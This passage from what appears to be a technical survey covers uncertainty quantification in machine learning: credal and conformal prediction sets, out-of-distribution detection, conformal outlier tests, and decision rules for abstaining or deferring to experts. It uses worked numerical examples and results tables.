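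Shrinking a credal set removes constraints, so the expected size of the Bernoulli set can't increase. Sets based on the average prediction, however, can grow. In one example from Javanmardi and colleagues, a smaller credal set reduces the expected size of the Bernoulli set from 2.49 to 2.28 labels but increases that of the set based on the average from 2 to 2.23.

Set size still doesn't identify the kind of uncertainty. For the blurred animal, the models agree on 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and the expected size is 1.889. Suppose that for the hairless cat one model predicts 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 and the other predicts 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05. Their average prediction is the same as for the blurred animal. Although the models disagree strongly about the cat, both photographs need two labels, and the expected size for the cat is almost the same, at 1.895.

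Random inclusion also has drawbacks. For the hairless cat, the program includes cat and dog with probability 18/19 each, so the set is empty once in 361 draws on average. In the earlier example, a user who draws {cat} has 80% coverage, not 90%, if the second model is right.

### When the coverage holds

If the credal set contains the true label distribution at every input, Bernoulli sets have the required coverage at every input. This doesn't contradict the limit on conditional coverage, because that limit applies to methods that assume nothing about the data, and this method makes a strong assumption about the credal sets. If the credal sets contain the true distribution at only 90% of inputs, as can happen with conformalized ones, coverage reaches the target at at least 90% of inputs.

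For credal sets of unknown validity, such as those from ordinary ensembles, Javanmardi and colleagues use conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to other losses that never increase as the prediction sets grow. The loss at an input is 1 if coverage falls below 90% and 0 otherwise. The method raises the coverage required under each ensemble member until enough calibration inputs reach 90% coverage under their true label distributions. With 99 calibration inputs and a tolerance of 10%, at least 90 inputs must reach that level. A new input then has coverage of at least 90% with probability at least 90%. The ensemble can train on single labels, so only calibration needs inputs with several labels.

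They tested this with an ensemble of 20 networks, dropping the eight furthest from the average. The table shows the share of test inputs whose coverage reached 90%, and the average size of the sets. The last column gives the average size of sets based on the averaged prediction and calibrated in the same way.

| Data (number of labels) | Share, uncalibrated | Share, calibrated | Size, uncalibrated | Size, calibrated | Size, averaged prediction |
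|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 52% | 90% | 1.09 | 1.45 | 1.40 |
| ChaosNLI (3) | 61% | 91% | 2.00 | 2.40 | 2.39 |
| MRI scan quality (2) | 33% | 94% | 1.36 | 1.93 | 1.93 |

Calibration clearly works, although for the MRI scans it works by returning both labels almost every time. The benefit of the credal set is less clear. Sets based on the averaged prediction reached the target equally often and were no larger. When the researchers added heavy noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, both versions met the target on only 57% of them. Calibrating with single labels instead of label distributions left the CIFAR-10 share at 52%.

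Building a conformalized credal set first made the prediction sets needlessly large. With credal sets valid for 90% of the CIFAR-10 images, the Bernoulli sets reached the coverage target on 97% of images but contained 6.55 of the ten labels on average. Javanmardi and colleagues explain that a prediction set can reach the target even when the credal set misses the true distribution, so requiring a valid credal set is stricter than necessary.

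### Credal sets from conformal p-values

Chau and colleagues derive a credal set from ordinary split conformal prediction, which needs only one label per input. They start from the conformal p-value of each label,

p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the label's score)/(n + 1).

The prediction set at error rate δ contains the labels with p-values above δ, so it discards most of the information in the p-values. Suppose the p-values for cat, dog and fox are 1, 0.30 and 0.02 for one photograph and 1, 0.06 and 0.02 for another. At a 5% error rate, both sets are {cat, dog}, although dog is much less plausible in the second photograph.

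To keep this information, Chau and colleagues raise the largest p-value to 1 if necessary. The credal set then contains every distribution that gives each group of labels a probability no higher than the largest p-value in the group. For the first photograph, dog and fox together can have a probability of at most 0.30, and fox alone at most 0.02. The largest distance between two distributions in the set always equals the second-largest p-value, which is 0.30 for the first photograph and 0.06 for the second. The Hartley measure is 0.31 bits for the first and 0.07 bits for the second. Once the p-values are sorted, computing this measure takes time proportional to the number of labels.

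They tested such summaries on selective prediction, in which the classifier makes no prediction for its most uncertain inputs, and on detecting images from a different source than the training data. In the next table, the selective-prediction figures are average accuracies over rejection rates from 0 to 90%. The shift-detection figures are the percentage of pairs in which the shifted image scores higher than the ordinary one, so chance level is 50. The set-size column gives the best result across three error rates.

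| Task and images | Hartley measure | Set size | Entropy of the model's probabilities | One minus the top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective, CIFAR-100 | 87.31 | 86.08 | 87.31 | 87.28 |
| Selective, Caltech-101 | 97.82 | 95.96 | 95.10 | 96.73 |
| Selective, Tiny ImageNet | 85.14 | 84.29 | 85.05 | 85.30 |
| Selective, ImageNetV2 | 88.07 | 87.06 | 85.14 | 86.88 |
| Shift, CIFAR-100 | 86.24 | 82.80 | 85.74 | 85.51 |
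| Shift, CIFAR-10.1 | 60.08 | 57.36 | 59.90 | 59.89 |
| Shift, Fashion-MNIST | 95.72 | 95.43 | 94.83 | 94.08 |
| Shift, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 68.93 | 65.31 | 68.63 | 68.55 |

The Hartley measure beat set size in every comparison. Set size can fail completely as a ranking. At a 10% error rate, it scored exactly 50 on all four shift tests, as it would if every image received one label. The Hartley measure's advantage over the model's own probabilities is smaller and depends on the conformity score, which in these results is one minus the label's probability. With three other common scores, one minus the model's top probability beat all the credal summaries in every selective-prediction test.

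The summaries rank inputs more finely but, as Chau and colleagues state, do not separate the two sources of uncertainty. The summaries measure what they call "total conformal uncertainty", a mixture of randomness in the labels, errors in the model and the limited number of calibration cases. In the example of the two coins, all tosses get the same conformity score, so heads and tails both have a p-value of 1, and the credal set runs from 0 to 1 for both coins. The width measure would therefore imply complete ignorance even about the coin that the forecaster knows is fair.

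For numerical outcomes, the p-values can't even be used to rank the inputs. With nine calibration days, the p-values of the possible temperatures are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, whatever the forecast. Chau and colleagues prove that, for common regression scores, any summary based only on these values is the same at every input. This can also hold for conformalized quantile regression, even though its intervals vary in width, because the p-values depend on the rank of each outcome's score and not on how far apart the outcomes are.

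## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A classifier trained only on cats and dogs will still give one of those labels to a photograph of an airplane. The airplane is an out-of-distribution input, one that comes from a different source than the training data. Researchers often try to detect such inputs by their high epistemic uncertainty. They reason that many models fit the training data about equally well, but that the data constrain the models' predictions only near the training inputs. The predictions can differ elsewhere, so a large difference between them suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

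The same argument supports using out-of-distribution detection as a proxy test for epistemic estimates, a practice that *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) notes is widespread. But the test can reward the wrong estimate if an input can be unfamiliar without causing disagreement.

### Models that agree far from the data

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, point out that Bayes' rule does not ensure that plausible models disagree about unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the modeler considers only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. A little data from one region is enough to identify g, which removes epistemic uncertainty everywhere, even where there are no data. If the true relationship changes outside that region, the model's predictions there will be wrong but show no epistemic uncertainty.

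Neural networks can represent far more than two functions, but networks with the same architecture and prior tend to extrapolate in similar ways. We can see how much the prior matters by comparing two models trained on a single point at x = 1, with a noise variance of 0.01. The first is a Gaussian process in which the correlation between the outputs at x and x′ is exp(−(x − x′)²/2), which depends only on the distance between x and x′. The second is a straight line through the origin whose slope has a prior variance of 1.

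| Input x | Epistemic variance, Gaussian process | Epistemic variance, line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.16 |

Both posteriors are exact. The Gaussian process has the same prior variance everywhere, and data reduce it only nearby, so its uncertainty roughly measures how few data are nearby. The line has zero uncertainty at x = 0, even though there are no data there.

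D'Angelo and Henning found that infinitely wide ReLU networks lack the properties that make this Gaussian process a good detector. The networks' prior variance changed from input to input, and the correlation between outputs did not track the distance between inputs. Finite networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo behaved similarly, so approximate inference is not the only problem. In a test on handwritten digits, D'Angelo and Henning compared the most uncertain of the familiar digits with the least uncertain picture of clothing, and the clothing received much lower uncertainty. This comparison shows that the scores overlap, but not that they often do.

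Detecting unfamiliar inputs can conflict with predicting accurately. In one experiment on data with a repeating pattern, a prior favoring repeating functions halved the test error, from 0.029 to 0.014, but also made the model confident far outside the training range. If the pattern continues there, that confidence is correct, because the inputs are predictable despite being far from the training data.

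### Unfamiliar objects and uncertain labels

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's uncertainty is about which of the known labels is right, whereas a detector has to decide whether the input comes from the training source. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may be sure that an airplane is a dog if the image has the features it uses to tell dogs from cats. If every member of an ensemble has learned those features, they will all call it a dog.

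Familiar inputs can also have uncertain labels. Many photographs in ImageNet show several objects, so more than one label is correct. Scores based on the networks' outputs separated these photographs from new kinds of object with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Li and colleagues also tested 14 networks with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, and on average more than 60% of the unfamiliar images were accepted.

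Failing to detect an input unlike the training data is sometimes harmless. A language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 95% of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI, as familiar. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may well have classified those examples correctly. Li and colleagues distinguish such shifts, which leave the correct label unchanged, from shifts that introduce new classes, for which no available label is correct.

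They also object to using epistemic uncertainty for detection. They argue that with unlimited training data, the posterior would narrow to a point and epistemic uncertainty would vanish, even though the model could still be shown an airplane, which is unlike its training data. To test this, they fitted a Bayesian last layer to features from an ImageNet network, using three classes. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached the performance of an ordinary network without a posterior.

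The argument assumes that the training data determine everything the model uses to predict unfamiliar inputs. This assumption fails in Young's trick coin example, where no amount of practice with a different coin changes the uncertainty. It is easily met by a last layer on fixed features, which uses the same few parameters for familiar and unfamiliar images. Still, the result suggests that Bayesian scores help most when data are scarce. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) found that Bayesian scores outperformed the corresponding non-Bayesian scores on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 5,000 training images or fewer.

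### Aleatoric estimates on unfamiliar inputs

Kendall and Gal concluded that aleatoric uncertainty does not rise on inputs unlike the training data. If so, a detector of such inputs should ignore it. *Scalable Uncertainty for Computer Vision with Functional Variational Inference* (2020) repeats the claim as a general fact. Kendall and Gal's depth experiment supports it, but their classifier's aleatoric entropy more than doubled on indoor scenes, whether they had trained it on all the street scenes or only a quarter of them. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* calls the claim misleading.

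*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) reports a more direct test that left each class out of training in turn. Both the aleatoric and epistemic estimates rose on images of the missing class. With the entropy-based split, the aleatoric estimate detected the missing class better than mutual information did. Christensen and colleagues often found the same.

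*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) argues that aleatoric uncertainty is undefined for an input that the training source never produces, because the true probability of a label given that input would be zero divided by zero. A network still outputs probabilities there, but no training example has corrected them. When the paper's experiments trained several networks on the same data, the entropy of their predictions for the same unfamiliar input could range from low to high. Using this entropy, the aleatoric estimate, to detect unfamiliar inputs can therefore help on one data set but give wrong results on another.

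### Measuring density instead

Mukhoti and colleagues propose measuring familiarity directly. Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), needs only one network.

1. Train a classifier while limiting how much it can stretch or shrink the distances between inputs.
2. Take the features of each training image, meaning the numbers that the next-to-last layer outputs, and fit a Gaussian to each class.
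3. For a new input, calculate the combined density of these Gaussians at its features. A low density means high epistemic uncertainty.
4. Use the entropy of the class probabilities as the aleatoric estimate.

Suppose cats and dogs are equally common and we observe a single feature. Within each class the feature is Gaussian with variance 1, and its mean is −2 for cats and 2 for dogs.

| Photograph | Feature | Probability of dog | Density |
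|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | 2 | 0.9997 | 0.20 |
| Blurred animal | 0 | 0.5 | 0.054 |
| Airplane | 8 | almost 1 | 0.000000003 |

The class probabilities identify the blurred animal, and the density identifies the airplane. But if the network gives the airplane a feature near 2, the density is high and the method misses it. This is called feature collapse, and the limit in step 1 is meant to prevent it. In an example from Li and colleagues, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks produced features for dogs that overlapped heavily with those for cats. A score based on distance from the training features detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. Preserving distances between inputs may not be enough here, because images of a dog and a cat in the same pose can have similar pixel values.

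Another limitation of density is that it doesn't account for how unfamiliar inputs are distributed. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) treats detection as distinguishing two input distributions, p_id for familiar inputs and p_ood for unfamiliar ones. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best score is the ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x), and a density model supplies only the denominator.

In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs are Gaussian around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with variance 1. The ratio of the unfamiliar density to the familiar density rises with x, so ranking inputs by this ratio is the same as ranking them by x, which gives an AUROC of 0.921. Ranking them by low density under the familiar distribution, which here means distance from 0, gives 0.855. If the unfamiliar inputs lie around −2 instead, ranking by x gives 0.079, but ranking by low density still gives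 0.855. Density is therefore a sensible choice when the designer doesn't know where unfamiliar inputs will lie, although it is rarely the best score for any particular kind of unfamiliar input.

Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs gives information about the numerator, but only for inputs like those examples. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain about a collection of other images. The network became better at detecting most kinds of new object, but its accuracy on familiar objects under changed conditions fell by more than ten percentage points.

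Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, make the plausibility of the input a third source of uncertainty, which they call domain uncertainty. They argue that a model should represent the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes,

p(x, y | D) = p(x | D) · p(y | x, D).

The first factor expresses domain uncertainty, and the second contains the aleatoric and epistemic parts. The idea has a precedent in the "distributional uncertainty" of Prior Networks, which the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* dates to 2018. If epistemic uncertainty means not knowing the true probability of y given x, it makes sense to have a separate term for how rare x is. The model based on a repeating pattern had low epistemic uncertainty far from its data, but its domain uncertainty there should be high.

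The joint distribution does not solve the problem of the missing numerator, though. Li and colleagues note that a density also depends on how the designer records the input. If x is uniform from 0 to 1, its density is the same at every value. If the designer records x² instead, the density at x = 1 is one-tenth of the density at x = 0.1, although the inputs are the same.

### Which score detects which shift

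Mukhoti and colleagues compared detectors on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The next table gives each detector's AUROCs in percent, averaged over 25 runs. SVHN contains images of house numbers, which look quite unlike the training photographs, while CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet contain photographs of other everyday objects. DUQ measures an input's distance from a center for each class, and SNGP adds a Gaussian process to the network's last layer.

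| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, one ordinary network | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| DUQ, distance | 93.7 | 85.9 | 86.8 |
| SNGP, entropy | 94.0 | 91.1 | 90.0 |
| DDU, feature density | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Five networks, total entropy | 97.7 | 92.1 | 90.1 |
| Five networks, mutual information | 97.2 | 91.3 | 90.9 |

Feature density was best on house numbers and Tiny ImageNet, and the ensemble's total entropy was best on CIFAR-100. The survey rates single-pass density and distance methods, including DUQ, among the best detectors given how little computation they need, but DUQ did worse than an ordinary network's entropy on all three of these tests.

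Total entropy does well in this comparison partly because most CIFAR-10 images have clear labels, so few familiar images have high entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore added ambiguous digits to MNIST and tested the network on pictures of clothing. Feature density could separate the ambiguous digits from the clothing as long as the network preserved distances, but entropy could not.

More recent comparisons mostly favor mutual information over the alternatives they tested.

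- *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compares epistemic measures derived from different losses, using ImageNet as the familiar data. With a Laplace approximation, mutual information reached an AUROC of 0.789 on ImageNet-O, a set of difficult unfamiliar images, compared with 0.713 for the squared-error measure and 0.678 for the zero-one measure. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.935, 0.892 and 0.894.
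- In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), mutual information was the more informative score for telling CIFAR-10 images from the familiar CIFAR-100. The highest class probability was better for finding mistakes on familiar images, which can come from either kind of uncertainty.
- *GEM-FI* (2026) presents an evidential network trained on CIFAR-10. Mutual information and the network's total evidence separated familiar images from CIFAR-100 and house numbers more clearly than entropy or the highest class probability did.

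These results conflict with the tests on left-out classes, where the aleatoric estimate did better. The studies use different networks and approximations, and the ranking also changes with ensemble and network size, as described earlier. Total entropy is adequate when familiar inputs have clear labels, but mutual information or feature density is preferable when many familiar inputs are ambiguous. No score is reliable for new classes that closely resemble the old ones. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar images and new ImageNet-like objects, whereas an ordinary detector is not trained on both. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet images, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95.

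### Loss of conformal coverage

An unfamiliar input also breaks the exchangeability that conformal coverage depends on. Suppose a temperature forecast's errors on the calibration days are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 degree, so the 90% interval extends 1.64 degrees either way. In a new climate, the forecast is on average 2 degrees too low. The interval keeps its width but covers only 36% of outcomes. If a fifth of the days come from the new climate, overall coverage falls to 79%.

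A prediction set doesn't show whether the input is unlike the training data. A confident classifier can produce a small set for an unfamiliar input, as it did for the clipped cat.

If only the mix of inputs changes, and we know how much more or less common each kind has become, we can restore average coverage by weighting the calibration cases to match the new mix. But weighting can't help with a kind of input that never occurs among the calibration cases.

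### Conformal tests for outliers

Conformal methods can also test whether an input is unlike the training data. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses any score for how unusual an input is, such as one based on low feature density. The method calculates this score for calibration inputs not used in training, then uses those scores to convert a new input's score into a conformal p-value, with the same formula as for labels.

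Suppose only two of 99 calibration photographs are at least as unusual as the new one. The new photograph's p-value is then (1 + 2)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. A new photograph from the same source as the calibration photographs gets a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, by the ranking argument behind conformal coverage. Flagging photographs with p-values of 0.05 or less therefore gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, whichever score is used to measure how unusual they are. The calibration photographs don't need labels.

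This guarantee averages over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration inputs, the actual false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so a company with an unlucky set could have far too many false alarms for as long as it uses that set. Bates and colleagues construct adjusted p-values to address this. With a probability the user chooses, their false-alarm rates stay within the limit at every threshold at once. The adjustment can make the test miss more outliers.

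Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. If 20 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a 5% rate produces about 500 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 25 is correct even if the test flags all 20. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs to a chosen α. It sorts the m p-values and flags the inputs with the k smallest, where k is the largest number for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m.

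The p-values are not independent, because they all use the same calibration data. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate. Fisher's method, which combines many p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers, gives too many false alarms under this dependence. With a large calibration set and three times as many test inputs, its false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can require a lot of calibration data. With α = 10%, flagging exactly 20 of 10,000 inputs requires p-values of at most 0.0002, which are possible only with at least 4,999 calibration inputs.

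None of these guarantees ensures that a test will detect an unfamiliar input. In the Gaussian example, where familiar inputs lie around 0 and the false-alarm rate is 5%, a test based on distance from 0 detects 52% of unfamiliar inputs around 2. A test based on x itself detects 64% of them, but it detects almost no unfamiliar inputs around −2. If a network gives a photograph of an airplane the features of a typical dog, the photograph may have a p-value of 0.5, which means only that about half the calibration photographs had scores at least as unusual.

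## When to abstain and when to seek information

A system that flags a photograph as unfamiliar can answer anyway, decline to answer, or pay for help. In a study of machines that read characters, Chow (1957) assigned losses to errors, rejections and correct readings. His 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections is the usual source for Chow's rule, under which a system abstains when the expected loss of its best answer exceeds the loss of abstaining.

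Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and abstaining has a loss of ε. The best answer is the most probable label, and its expected loss is one minus its probability. The system should therefore abstain when that probability is below 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2, it answers only if the label's probability is at least 80%.

### When total uncertainty is enough

Chow's rule takes the true probabilities as known. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) compares it with the rule for a Bayesian who has learned from limited data. The loss depends on the answer and the outcome but not on which parameter setting is right, so its expected value depends on the Bayesian's belief only through the predictive distribution, as with the losses for training a network to report epistemic uncertainty. The split into aleatoric and epistemic parts therefore can't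 affect the decision. The Bayesian should abstain when total uncertainty, measured by this loss, exceeds ε, the loss from abstaining. For example, calling the next toss has an expected loss of 0.5 for both a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias, so someone who can decline either bet at a loss of 0.2 should decline both.

This conclusion holds only if the predictive distribution is correct and the penalty for abstaining is the same for every input. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Suppose a classifier's probabilities are accurate for dogs, but only 70% of the photographs to which it gives a 0.9 probability of cat show cats. A threshold of 0.8 for both classes would accept those cat predictions.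 Raising the threshold to 0.95 for cats alone would reject them without losing good predictions about dogs.

An epistemic estimate can help in a similar way if the classifier is overconfident mainly where an ensemble disagrees. The epistemic estimate then corrects the estimate of total uncertainty rather than replacing it.

### Asking someone who might know

When abstaining means handing the case to a person, the expected loss from abstaining is rarely the same for every case, because that person will also get some cases wrong. In 2018, Madras and colleagues included the expert's performance in the training objective, an approach called learning to defer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes the resulting rule as deferring when the system's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for asking.

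Suppose an error carries a loss of 1, consulting an expert carries a loss of 0.2, and the system follows the expert's answer. The table compares three questions on which the system can do no better than guess.

| Question | Cost of guessing | Cost of consulting | Epistemic part of the 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next toss of a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 | 0 |
| Next toss of a coin whose bias only the expert knows | 0.5 | 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 | 0.25 |
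| A yes-or-no question the expert can answer | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The total uncertainty is the same in every row, but the system should guess on the fair toss and consult an expert on the other two questions. Nobody knows how a fair coin will land, so paying an expert would add a fee without improving the guess.

Comparing the epistemic part with the fee gives the right decision here because the expert knows the true probabilities, so the expert's expected loss is the aleatoric uncertainty A. Consulting the expert is worthwhile when the total uncertainty T exceeds A plus the fee, that is, when the epistemic part T − A exceeds the fee.

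Franc and Paplham derive the same rule without an expert. They penalize each answer only by its regret, the loss beyond that of a predictor using the true probabilities, and give each abstention a fixed penalty δ. The best policy is then to abstain when expected regret, the epistemic uncertainty, exceeds δ. They call this the epistemic reject option.

In one example, a regression has noise variance 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)². Its ten training inputs come from a standard normal distribution, so most lie near x = 0. The noise variance at x = 0 is 2.66, so a rule that abstains when total uncertainty exceeds 2 gives no answer where the data are most plentiful. The epistemic variance, which comes from not knowing the true line, is only about 0.3 there, so a rule that abstains when epistemic uncertainty exceeds 1 does answer. Answering there makes sense if the only alternative is a better-trained model,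 which would face the same noise. For someone who can decline a noisy bet, the rule based on total uncertainty is better.

### The value of information

Real experts don't know the true probabilities. They may have less information than the model, or information that it lacks. A more general rule compares the expected loss of the best action now with the expected loss of the best action after receiving some information. The difference is the value of information, and the information is worth getting if its value exceeds its cost. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the idea to Blackwell, Lindley, DeGroot and Howard. In the terms of *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, this value is the expected reduction in uncertainty, with uncertainty measured by the expected loss of the best action.

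Information has value only if it could lead to a better action. For the coin of unknown bias, one practice toss lowers the chance of a wrong call from 1/2 to 1/3, so it is worth 1/6. A second toss is worth nothing. If the first lands heads, the forecaster will call heads. A second head would support that call, and a tail would return her forecast to 1/2, where heads is as good a call as tails. Yet after the first head, the mutual information between the second toss and the bias is 0.197 bits. Three tosses together lower the chance of a wrong call to 0.3, so a forecaster who values one toss at a time would stop too early if tosses took little effort.

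The value of seeking information also depends on which information is available. Suppose a model assigns each of two scans a 0.5 probability of showing a tumor. The first scan is blurred because the patient moved, and half of all patients with scans this blurred have tumors. The second is sharp, but it comes from a new type of machine whose images the model hasn't learned to classify. Getting a second scan or a radiologist's opinion adds 0.2 to the loss. Either one reduces the chance of error to 5% if it helps and leaves it at 50% if it doesn't.

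| Scan | Guess | Radiologist reads the scan | Second scan on the same machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred by movement | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Sharp, from the new machine | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.7 |

Given the blurred image, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and no amount of training data would remove it. A sharper image removes most of it by changing the input. For the scan from the new machine, the uncertainty is epistemic, and labeled scans from that machine would reduce it for later patients, though probably too late for this one. Knowing the kind of uncertainty narrows the choice, but asking for more information can still help when the uncertainty is aleatoric.

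*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Mukherjee et al.) recommends collecting more data when epistemic uncertainty is high, sending cases with high aleatoric uncertainty to a human reviewer, and abstaining when both are high. Its example of ambiguity is a restaurant review that reads "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." If competent readers disagree about whether this is praise, a reviewer who can see the rest of the customer's comments, or who has the authority to settle unclear cases, would be more useful than one who can only add another opinion. The scan from the new machine should also go to a human reviewer, although its uncertainty is epistemic.

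### Which score picks the cases to withhold

Researchers usually test abstention by selective prediction, measuring the average loss on the remaining cases at every rejection rate. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* proves that the loss averaged over all rates is lowest if the system rejects cases in order of expected loss, highest first. If the predictive distribution is sound, this is also the order of total uncertainty when that uncertainty is measured with the same loss as the test.

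The choice of loss can reverse the order in which predictions should be withheld. Suppose a classifier gives three labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for one photograph, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for another. The chance of error is 0.5 for the first photograph and 0.4 for the second, so a user who counts errors should abstain on the first. The entropies are 1 and 1.37 bits, so a user who scores the probabilities by log loss should abstain on the second. In an experiment with random forests predicting forest cover type, matching the uncertainty measure to the loss gave the best results for all three losses tested, with the clearest benefit when the loss counted errors.

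The paper therefore questions the common practice of using selective prediction to judge epistemic measures, which its three authors had all done in earlier work. An accurate epistemic measure can do badly on this test because it leaves out noise, which also causes errors. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), total uncertainty also beat either part alone for language models answering questions.

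The epistemic part deserves extra weight if a system must limit avoidable errors as well as errors overall. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* considers a system that answers as many cases as possible while keeping both the average loss and the average regret of its answers within set limits. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the prices of tightening these limits, the system should answer when

μ₁T + μ₂E = μ₁A + (μ₁ + μ₂)E

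is below a threshold, where E is the true epistemic part. Neither price is negative, so the epistemic part always gets at least as much weight as the aleatoric part. The weights are equal when only the loss limit matters, and A drops out when only the regret limit does.

The study then tested fourteen methods on images that several people had labeled, using the shares of their labels as the true probabilities. It ranked the methods by how well their epistemic estimates reduced loss, and then by how well they reduced regret. On CIFAR-10H, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with about fifty labels each, the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.96. However, regret made up 69% of the loss there, and ordering the images by loss or by regret gave nearly the same result, with a correlation of 0.99, so the agreement doesn't show that the distinction is unimportant in general.

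The two goals can favor different methods when less of the loss is avoidable. On the Treeversity#6 collection, training on the full label distributions instead of single labels reduced regret's share of the loss from 59% to 23%, and the correlation between the two goals' rankings of methods fell from 0.98 to 0.25. Separate estimates should be most useful in such cases, but those of current methods helped little. For the median method, the best weighted sum of its two estimates came only 9% closer to the optimal trade-offs than the better estimate alone. On the Pig collection, where loss and regret also differed clearly, the gain was 4%.

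Deferral also requires an estimate of what the expert knows. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) simulated three experts on noisy CIFAR-10 images, with a penalty of 0.05 per consultation and 1 per error. Each expert was knowledgeable about four of the ten classes, and none about dogs. The paper's method sent images to the more suitable experts, so the experts it consulted were substantially more accurate than those the comparison methods consulted. A model that deferred whenever it was uncertain would also have incurred the consultation penalty for images of dogs.

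### Abstaining by the size of a conformal set

A system that uses conformal prediction can decide whether to answer by checking whether the prediction set is small enough. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes systems that defer when the set exceeds a size the user chooses. With two classes, the natural choice is to answer only when the set contains exactly one label.

It is tempting to think that 95% coverage then means that 95% of the answers are right. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, show why this is wrong. A set with both labels always contains the true one, and an empty set never does, so all the remaining misses fall on the single-label sets. If n cases produce e empty sets and s single-label sets at an error rate of ε, the estimated error rate among the answers is

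(nε − e)/s.

Suppose that in binary classification, 1,000 cases produce 700 sets with both labels, 300 with one and none that are empty. At 95% coverage, about 50 sets miss the true label. All 50 are among the 300 single-label sets, so the error rate when the model gives a single answer is about 17%, not 5%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues report that earlier papers used several different formulas for this rate, none of them fully correct. For split conformal prediction, the formula must also allow for a calibration set that is unrepresentative by chance.

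Producing more single-label sets at the same coverage can lower this error rate. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) introduces a conformity score for this purpose. The score often reduces the share of sets that don't have exactly one label by about 20%, with a small increase in average set size. In the example, 20% fewer two-label sets would mean 440 answers, so the same 50 misses would give an error rate of about 11%.

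Another remedy is to calibrate on the kind of cases the system answers. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that coverage on selected cases can be far below the nominal rate, and describes computing the threshold from selected calibration cases only. If a system answers whenever its top probability is at least 0.8, it should calibrate on cases that meet this condition. The coverage guarantee then applies to the cases it selects, which *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) calls selection-conditional coverage. But the guarantee is still for prediction sets, so the system may not be able to give every selected case a single answer. If 13% of the top labels among these cases are wrong, some sets need more than one label to reach 95% coverage.

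Even this guarantee holds only on average over the answered cases, so the clipped cat, which the classifier confidently called a dog, still gets a single wrong label.

Set size also does not show whether a consultation would help. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues interpret a two-label set as a sign of ambiguity and an empty set as a sign of novelty, but this interpretation depends on the conformity score. When the score was one minus the label's probability, the blurred animal got two labels at a threshold of 0.70 and none at 0.45, although it resembled many training photographs.

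## Language models and robots that ask for help

Suppose a user tells a robot, "Put the bowl in the microwave," when two ceramic bowls are on the counter, and half the people who say this mean the left one. The language model that plans the robot's actions can learn that proportion from data, but more training won't reveal which bowl this user means, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. The user can still remove it by answering one question. The true probability of "left" is 1/2 given the instruction alone, and 0 or 1 given the instruction and the answer.

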